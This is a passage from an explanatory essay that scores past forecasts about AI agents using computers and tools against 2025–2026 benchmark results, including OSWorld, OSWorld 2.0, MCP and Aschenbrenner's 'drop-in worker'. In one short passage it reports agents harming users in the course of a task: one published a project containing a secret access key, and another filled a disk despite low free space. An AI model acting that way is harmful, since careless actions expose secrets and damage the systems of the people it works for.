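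The size of the survey's error depends on which systems count. The median forecast was 60%. At the end of 2025, the best system of any kind scored 72.6%, and the best system with a single attempt scored 67.1%. The best general model without extra control software or a special channel for running code scored 62.9%, only 2.9 points above the forecast.

Over the following months, such models nearly caught up with the engineered systems:

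| Date | Best system of any kind | Best general model on its own | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | CoAct-1, 60.8% | Claude Sonnet 4, 43.9% | 16.9 |
| End of December 2025 | Agent S3, 72.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | 9.7 |
| End of April 2026 | Holo3, 80.4% | Kimi K2.6, 73.1% | 7.3 |
| 7 August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, 90.2% | Claude Fable 5, 86.0% | 4.2 |

The April record was a sign of change, because Holo3 is a single model with special training for computer use. But the engineered systems' lead didn't shrink steadily. In May 2026, the system Pointer Agent temporarily widened it to about 10 points. The official list also adds some models late. Anthropic's own figures, which R&D World (2026) collected in June, already put Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4%. By those figures, the engineered systems had no lead in early summer.

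A fairer comparison keeps the model the same. OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% on its own in July 2025 and 56.0% inside Agent S2.5, an earlier version of Simular's system, a gain of 33 points. The 56.0% score was also above the 31.3% of a model that OpenAI had trained specifically for computer use. In 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on its own and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent, a gain of only 9.4 points.

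But stronger models have less room to improve. Agent S2.5 eliminated 43% of o3's failures, and Pointer Agent eliminated 34% of Sonnet's. So the engineering still removed a larger share of errors than the harness comparisons on coding tasks would suggest. These are only two pairs, and the systems differ in more than their age, since Pointer Agent could also run code.

The scores are most useful as evidence about dedicated architecture. In mid-2025, the best way to operate a desktop was to surround a language model with other components, and a year later a single model could do almost as well. The scores are much weaker evidence about training environments, because Chrome and LibreOffice are familiar programs and a lab could have trained its model on thousands of similar tasks. A forecast about custom engineering would have to specify a single model that uses only a screenshot, a mouse and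 a keyboard, and test it on programs that its developer hadn't used in training.

### Photoshop, flights and taxes

Sholto Douglas made forecasts about everyday jobs instead of benchmarks. In the May 2025 interview, Patel suggested that computer use might be where language models were in 2007, with years of research still ahead. Douglas disagreed because he saw no fundamental difference between computer use and software engineering, though tasks with clear feedback were slightly harder to set up for computer use. Patel then asked him for predictions.

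Douglas's first forecast was that by May 2026 a model would "totally" be able to apply three effects in a row in Photoshop, including some that required selecting part of the work. He was probably right. The job is short and much like the image-editing tasks in OSWorld, and by June 2026 leading models completed more than 80% of all OSWorld tasks. But OSWorld's image-editing tasks use GIMP, and no one has published a success rate for Photoshop itself, so the forecast remains unresolved.

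Douglas also agreed that flight booking would be "totally solved" by the same date. OpenAI demonstrated its ChatGPT agent booking a trip on Expedia in July 2025, but one successful demonstration doesn't show that an agent rarely fails, which "solved" implies. According to the AI Futures Project, computer-use agents struggled to attract many users in 2025. This may mean that people didn't trust them to book travel, but low use could also have other causes, such as price or habit. Without a measured success rate for 2026, this forecast is unresolved too.

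His colleague Trenton Bricken said that the first time he tried an early internal version of Anthropic's system, it planned a camping trip for him, checked the weather and navigated a US government booking site. He still thought reliability was the problem, because real websites are full of cookie notices and other interruptions.

Douglas was much more cautious about taxes. He expected that in May 2026 a model could click through the tax program TurboTax and search a user's email for documents, but could not do the whole job with "a high degree of trust". When Patel asked about the end of 2026, Douglas said it would depend on whether someone at a lab cared enough to train a model to interpret the tax code. He thought one person could solve the problem in a month.

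That condition makes the forecast nearly impossible to refute, since any failure could be blamed on nobody having cared. It also gives some support to the engineering claim. Patel asked whether models at the end of 2026 would still be unable to do things without explicit training, and Douglas didn't rule it out. But he expected models to manage the tax program without special effort, with the extra training going toward understanding tax law, so the tool itself would no longer be the obstacle. A month of one person's time is also not much, although it would add up if every profession needed its own.

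Douglas was most confident about company expenses. He said models would "absolutely" fill out receipts and expense reports reliably by the end of 2026, and he expected them to flag uncertain items.

### An expense claim with complications

A newer benchmark includes this kind of job. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) introduces 108 long tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original. Its main example is an expense claim in an old-fashioned company portal called ExpenseFlow. The agent has to:

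1. read the company's rules in a PDF
2. find the right amounts among receipts, emails and bank records
3. recover the employee's details from an earlier report
4. change its plan when a new email arrives partway through
5. ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the claim

The researchers built 31 websites for these tasks, so at first many of the pages couldn't have been in the models' training data. That makes this a better test of unfamiliar tools than the original OSWorld. The researchers have since released the sites and tasks, so developers can now practise on them.

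Software checks each task at about 27 points on average. A task counts as complete only if it passes every check, while the partial score also gives credit for passing some of them. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, completing 20.6% of tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. Each attempt cost about $72, or roughly $350 per completed task. The same model completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified.

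The agents could mostly operate the screen. They failed because they forgot instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

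GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, files and programming interfaces, while Opus 4.7 split its work evenly between those and the screen. GPT-5.5's approach worked well when a program's data were easy to reach, but the model sometimes missed requirements that appeared only on the screen.

Some of the errors would matter to an employer even if the task succeeded. In one case, an agent published a software project without noticing that it contained a secret access key. In another, an agent saw that the computer had 398 MB of free space and downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway, which filled the disk.

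### Scores at the end of 2026

Scores on the original benchmark have little room left to rise. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified and the best engineered system 90.2%, well above the students' 72.4%. If about 10% of the tasks are still faulty, as Epoch AI found in an earlier version, 90% may be close to the highest score a system can legitimately get.

Progress on the longer tasks has been fast. By 5 December, Claude Opus 5 led Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard with a partial score of 77.7%. It completed 44.3% of tasks, more than twice the completion rate of June's best model. On the tasks it didn't complete, it earned about 60% of the credit on average, up from 43% for Opus 4.8.

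Reporting these results to a decimal place overstates their certainty. In a second entry on the same leaderboard, Opus 5 completed only 31.4% of tasks with the same effort setting. Steel.dev, which tracks results from many sources, warns that the August release of the benchmark changed both the tasks and the grading. It lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 41.7% of tasks complete and a partial score of 77.9%, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading for that run.

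OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra got a partial score of 72.6% on these tasks, compared with 70.2% for Opus 5 and 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. (The survey's 72.6% was the share of short tasks that a system completed, so the match is a coincidence.) Astra took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75 for Sol. OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that Astra completed in full.

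Dedicated systems no longer lead in accuracy on this benchmark. In Simular's own tests, its newest agent, which combines a language model with symbolic software, completed 28.3% of the tasks. Its advantage is price. It cost $15.70 per task attempted, or about $56 per task completed, less than a sixth of the cost with Opus 4.8 in June.

Changes to a general harness still help a little. Letting the model send several actions at once instead of one at a time raised the completion rate of Opus 4.8 from 18.5% to 20.6% and that of Opus 4.7 from 13.9% to 18.2%. Neither improvement required any work specific to a website or program.

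Douglas's forecast about expense reports runs until the end of December. An ordinary claim with three clear receipts is far easier than the ExpenseFlow task, and current models may well handle it. OpenAI says that Astra now asks the user a question when the answer could change the result, which would address one of the main failures in June. But the forecast requires models to file reports "reliably", and at best they complete fewer than half of the long office tasks in this benchmark. The forecast looks plausible for simple claims and too optimistic for complicated ones. Judging it fairly would require success rates from companies that let models file real claims.

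## Broader predictions from 2021 to 2024 and how they turned out

A forecast such as "80% on OSWorld by the end of 2025" is easy to check. Most predictions about tool use are looser, and the verdict depends on how one reads the words. Following the same steps each time leaves less room for argument:

1. Quote the prediction and its date.
2. Decide which claim it supports: scale-only, scale-plus-training or engineering.
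3. Name the evidence that resolves it.
4. Mark it right, partly right, wrong or open.

A correct forecast also deserves more credit if it was hard to make. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside review of an essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, graded each prediction's difficulty from 1 (people already knew it) to 5 (no existing trend pointed to it).

Almost any vague old prediction about "assistants" fits one of the many AI products that now exist, so it helps to check whether the mechanism the forecaster described also came true. Scoring only famous predictions is also misleading, because people remember the ones that worked. The four forecasters below are all well known and all expected fast progress, so their results are weak evidence of how often optimists are right.

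### Kokotajlo's bureaucracies

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, tells a year-by-year story of AI from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on. He expected events to diverge from the story quickly. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and later joined OpenAI and led *AI 2027*.

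For 2022, he predicted "the first prompt programming libraries" (reusable code for writing prompts and linking calls to a model) and the first "bureaucracies" (systems in which several such calls do different jobs). In his example, a user types "Buy me a USB stick", and one bureaucracy interprets the command and activates a "smart buyer" skill. That skill is a smaller bureaucracy that searches the web, compares prices and reviews, and makes the purchase. Another skill, "web dev", builds websites.

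This is close to the design of MRKL, in which a router picks a module that engineers have built in advance, so it supports the engineering claim. The timing was right, since Karpas and colleagues published MRKL in 2022 and LangChain, a popular open-source library for linking model calls, appeared that October. Kokotajlo was also right that the systems of 2022 wouldn't be very useful yet.

His prediction for 2025 was partly right. He wrote that "what's cool is making them run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs", and that companies would employ experts to invent cleverer designs. Models did run longer, and engineered systems such as Agent S3 led OSWorld at the end of the year. But by August 2026 a single model had nearly caught up, and on software faults Claude Code was no more accurate than a 100-line loop. Nobody now has to build a "smart buyer" component, because a general model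 with a browser can search, compare and buy in the same loop it uses for other tasks.

When Collier (2026) asked about bureaucracies in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo called them "basically the same concept as agent frameworks". The comparison is fair for systems in which one agent calls another and a third reviews the work. Counting a single model in a loop would be too generous, because the 2021 text describes separate skills that people assemble.

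His entry for 2026 begins, "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." He wrote that "all the things people in 2021 dreamed about doing with GPT-3" now work, and that this "just took bigger and more advanced models". The date was remarkably accurate, though he told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. This prediction was also partly right, since assistants can now shop and book online, but "all the things" was too strong. Nobody has published a success rate for purchases, and the best models complete fewer than half of the long office tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

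Kokotajlo was least accurate about how developers would build AI assistants. He expected them to put a large pretrained model inside a bureaucracy in 2025 and train the whole system by reinforcement learning to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts. Training on more games would then produce the assistants of 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that an AI first beat people at Diplomacy in late 2022. That system, Brown's Cicero, did not lead to general assistants.

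Reinforcement learning turned pretrained models into agents, as he had predicted. But he told Collier that developers used custom environments with mathematics, coding and web research problems, and that he had been "totally wrong" about games. He hadn't considered how expensive it is for a model to process the images in a video game, or how little money a company would make from a model that could play one.

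*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* covers 35 predictions on all subjects for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 predictions that were entirely right, 9 that were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 that were wrong. The share entirely right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on the last. The grades are rough because the reviewer spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. The review also found the predictions a little too pessimistic about capabilities. For example, Kokotajlo wrote that in 2024 models that write notes to themselves would still work much less well than people had hoped. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length in text.

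### Adept's plan to train on all software

Adept, a San Francisco start-up, bet on training from the beginning. In July 2022 its chief executive, David Luan, told Fortune (2022) that the goal was "a universal teammate". In an early demonstration, a user asked in plain English for the name and population of every country, and Adept's software fetched the data from a database.

In September, Adept's *ACT-1* (2022) introduced a model that could operate a web browser. Adept defined general intelligence as the ability to do anything a person can do at a computer, and it called a model "trained to use every software tool, API, and webapp that exists" a practical path to it. A browser extension gave ACT-1 a simplified version of each page, and the model chose which element to click or where to type. Adept designed this format to work across websites. In sped-up demonstrations, ACT-1 did a job in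 the sales software Salesforce that normally takes more than ten clicks, and it combined several programs to complete a task.

Adept's plan supports the scale-plus-training claim, but its wording is ambiguous. If a model had to train on every existing program, each new program would require more work, as the engineering claim predicts. But Adept's general page format suggests the company hoped that training on some programs would transfer to others.

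Adept's prediction was partly right. Other companies' models have since done much of what it described. The best general models now complete most short desktop tasks, but they still fail more than half of the long ones, and none is close to using "every software tool".

Adept also predicted that in "a few years" people would do most of their computing in natural language, and that today's graphical interfaces would seem as archaic as landline phones. Four years later, most people still click and tap, so the forecast was wrong on any ordinary reading of "a few years". But it was about people's habits and doesn't bear on how models learn to use tools. A related forecast, that manuals would be "for models, not for people", has partly come true. Programmers now write tool descriptions for models, but people still read manuals.

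Adept didn't last in its original form. It had raised more than $410 million and was valued at more than $1 billion, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024). In June 2024, Amazon hired Luan, four other co-founders and some of their colleagues. It also licensed Adept's technology, according to an internal memo obtained by GeekWire. Adept said it changed direction because building both general intelligence and a product for businesses would have required "significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models", as quoted in AWSInsider's *Amazon Snags Adept Execs* (2024).

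At Amazon, Luan's team built Nova Act, a service for automating work in a web browser. CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs* quotes him as satisfied to see it top research leaderboards "as the underdog". GeekWire reported that he left Amazon after less than two years. According to the conference page for Khandelwal's *Agents, codebases, and teams* (2026), Amazon closed the San Francisco lab in July 2026 during wider layoffs. Amazon still sells Nova Act.

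Adept's fate is poor evidence against its method. Adept said the obstacle was the cost of training a strong general model, and companies that already had such models later built good computer-use agents. This fits the view that scale matters. But Adept was losing most of its founders, which gave it reason to choose a flattering explanation, and it may also have struggled to sell its product.

### Schulman on longer training and less data

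John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the company's post-training, the training that follows pretraining. In May 2024 he told Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that "even in one or two years" models would handle much more involved tasks. A model might "carry out a whole coding project" from high-level instructions instead of suggesting how to write a function. It would write the files, test the program, look at the output and perhaps try again.

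Schulman's prediction came true with a year to spare. By mid-2025, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were working in just this way. He hedged by saying "you could imagine", but he described the steps so precisely that the match doesn't depend on a generous reading.

He also gave the right reason. Most training data at the time showed single steps, and he expected developers to train models more on long projects. Yu and colleagues' results support this, since most of the base models they tested fixed no software faults until developers had trained them further.

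Schulman expected any kind of training on long projects to make models "a lot better", whether developers checked each step or only the final output. This prediction was too strong, because rewarding only whole attempts made a small model worse at customer-service tasks in the WEFT experiments. He was more cautious about how the resources needed would grow with the length of a task, and doubted that a clean scaling law would appear without a carefully designed experiment.

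His second forecast was that stronger models would need less data for each skill. With enough data, he said, developers could get a weak model to do almost anything, but it might take a lot of effort for each domain. A stronger model "might just do the right thing without any training data or any effort". In his main example, early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber, though they had no way to do either. OpenAI added roughly 30 examples in which the model explained that it lacked an ability, and the model generalized to abilities that weren't in the examples.

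Saying "I can't do that" is easier to learn than operating an unfamiliar program, so the example is weaker evidence than it might seem. Later evidence is mixed. Training on example calls helped the largest BgGPT model far less than the smallest, and Anthropic's customers use Claude with tools they define themselves. But Anthropic still trains Claude on a few exact tool formats, and labs still buy copies of individual applications.

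Schulman applied the same idea to recovering from errors and expected a few examples to be enough. Progress there has been slower. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests of June 2026, agents still put little effort into finding and fixing their own mistakes. His forecast about data was partly right.

### Human websites and the Model Context Protocol

Schulman also expected models to use websites designed for people "just by using vision", once their vision improved a bit. He didn't expect "the web to get totally redesigned to have APIs everywhere" (an API is an interface through which one program calls another), but he thought some site owners would want to offer models a good text version.

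The forecast about vision was right. General models now work from screenshots and outscore the students who set OSWorld's human baseline. They don't always use the screen, though, and GPT-5.5 mostly avoided it in OSWorld 2.0.

The industry also began building many connections designed for models. In November 2024, six months after the interview, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. OpenAI and Google announced support for it the following spring, and in December 2025 Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers.

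An MCP server is a program that makes a tool available in a standard format. If a user wants an assistant to add a meeting to a calendar, the assistant's harness first requests a list of tools from the calendar's server. The server returns the list with a description of each tool, and the harness adds it to the prompt. The rest works as in the calculator example, except that the harness passes the model's call to the server.

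The standard saves programmers from having to connect every assistant to every tool separately. Connecting 10 assistants to 100 tools could otherwise require 10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors. With MCP, each assistant and each tool needs to support the standard only once, which requires 10 + 100 = 110 pieces of software.

Schulman's forecast was right, despite MCP's success. He expected models to manage with human interfaces, but he predicted only that the web wouldn't be "totally" redesigned, and most websites still have no MCP server. Such a cautious forecast was easy to get right.

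The standard also gives the engineering claim only limited support. Each server takes human work for a specific tool, but one server works for every assistant that supports MCP, and it is often a thin layer over an existing API. Nobody has to train a model on the new tool or write rules for when to use it. MCP is useful only because models can read a description of an unfamiliar tool and call it correctly, an ability the scale-plus-training claim predicts.

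Developers have good reasons to write a server even for a model that can use the website. A call is quicker than a series of clicks, and a server can restrict what the model may do. Some databases have no graphical interface.

### Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that current models were "hobbled" and so appeared much less capable than they were. *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, uses "unhobbling" for improvements that bring out this ability without a better base model. His examples include step-by-step reasoning, tools, training on human feedback, and scaffolding (his word for an elaborate harness).

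"Unhobbling" covers both training and engineering, so its successes can support either side. Aschenbrenner cites tests by the evaluation group METR in which the GPT-4 base model scored 5% on a set of agent tasks. GPT-4 scored 20% with the post-training it had at release, and nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and scaffolding. The rise from 20% to nearly 40% combines three changes, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

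He also notes that GPT-4 solved about 2% of SWE-bench by itself and 14–23% inside Devin, a software agent. The harness looks so important in this comparison partly because the 2% came from a setup in which GPT-4 had to write a fix without running any commands. In 2026, when both simple and elaborate harnesses let the model run commands, the difference between them on such tasks mostly disappeared. Brown had expected scale to make this part of unhobbling unnecessary.

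Aschenbrenner made a more specific forecast, that developers would soon stop teaching models to use "individual isolated tools" and "simply enable models to use a computer like a human would". He expected this to happen "in one fell swoop", with models that understand images as well as text. A model could then join Zoom calls, send emails, read shared documents and use a company's apps. His forecast supports the scale-plus-training claim because one general skill would replace separate work on each tool.

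The forecast was partly right. The capability arrived quickly. Anthropic released a first version of computer use for Claude in October 2024, four months after the essay, and within two years general models had passed the student baseline on short desktop tasks. The phrase "one fell swoop" was less accurate, because labs trained their models on replicas of many separate websites and applications. Some of his examples, such as taking part in Zoom calls, have no benchmark.

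He expected the result by 2027 to be a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company like a new employee, uses its software and completes projects that would take a person weeks. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, concluded in March that tool use was on track but that the "drop-in coworker" hadn't arrived. Harris had Claude do most of the analysis and Google's Gemini criticise it, so the review is a useful summary of public evidence but hardly an independent expert judgement. Results on OSWorld 2.0 also suggest that such an agent hasn't arrived, since even the leading model fails most of the benchmark's long tasks, which take a person hours rather than weeks. The forecast remains open because its deadline hasn't passed.

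Aschenbrenner also predicted that the models in between would need "tons of schlep", meaning tedious work to change how companies operate and build the infrastructure that connects models to them. The thousands of MCP servers are that kind of infrastructure, and Harris finds that the trouble companies now have with integration matches the prediction. The prediction was right, but it supports the engineering claim only for a transitional period, because Aschenbrenner expected a drop-in worker to be far easier to integrate. If he is right about that too, much of this work will prove temporary.

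| Prediction | Date | Claim supported | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: the first prompt programming libraries and "bureaucracies" appear in 2022 | August 2021 | Engineering | Right |
| Kokotajlo: by 2025, progress comes from longer runs in cleverer "bureaucracies" | August 2021 | Engineering | Partly right |
| Kokotajlo: in 2026, assistants do everything people dreamed of in 2021, such as online shopping | August 2021 | Scale-plus-training | Partly right |
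| Kokotajlo: reinforcement learning turns pretrained models into agents | August 2021 | Scale-plus-training | Right |
| Kokotajlo: the training consists of Diplomacy and other games | August 2021 | Scale-plus-training | Wrong |
| Adept: one model learns to use all existing software | September 2022 | Scale-plus-training | Partly right |
| Adept: natural language replaces most use of graphical interfaces in "a few years" | September 2022 | None | Wrong |
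| Schulman: models carry out whole coding projects in one or two years, through training on longer tasks | May 2024 | Scale-plus-training | Right |
| Schulman: stronger models need little or no data for each task | May 2024 | Scale-plus-training | Partly right |
| Schulman: models use human websites by sight | May 2024 | Scale-plus-training | Right |
| Schulman: the web isn't "totally redesigned" around APIs | May 2024 | Scale-plus-training | Right, but easy |
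| Aschenbrenner: models learn to use a computer as people do, "in one fell swoop" | June 2024 | Scale-plus-training | Partly right |
| Aschenbrenner: until then, companies need "tons of schlep" to integrate models | June 2024 | Engineering, temporarily | Right |
| Aschenbrenner: drop-in remote workers arrive by 2027 | June 2024 | Scale-plus-training | Open |
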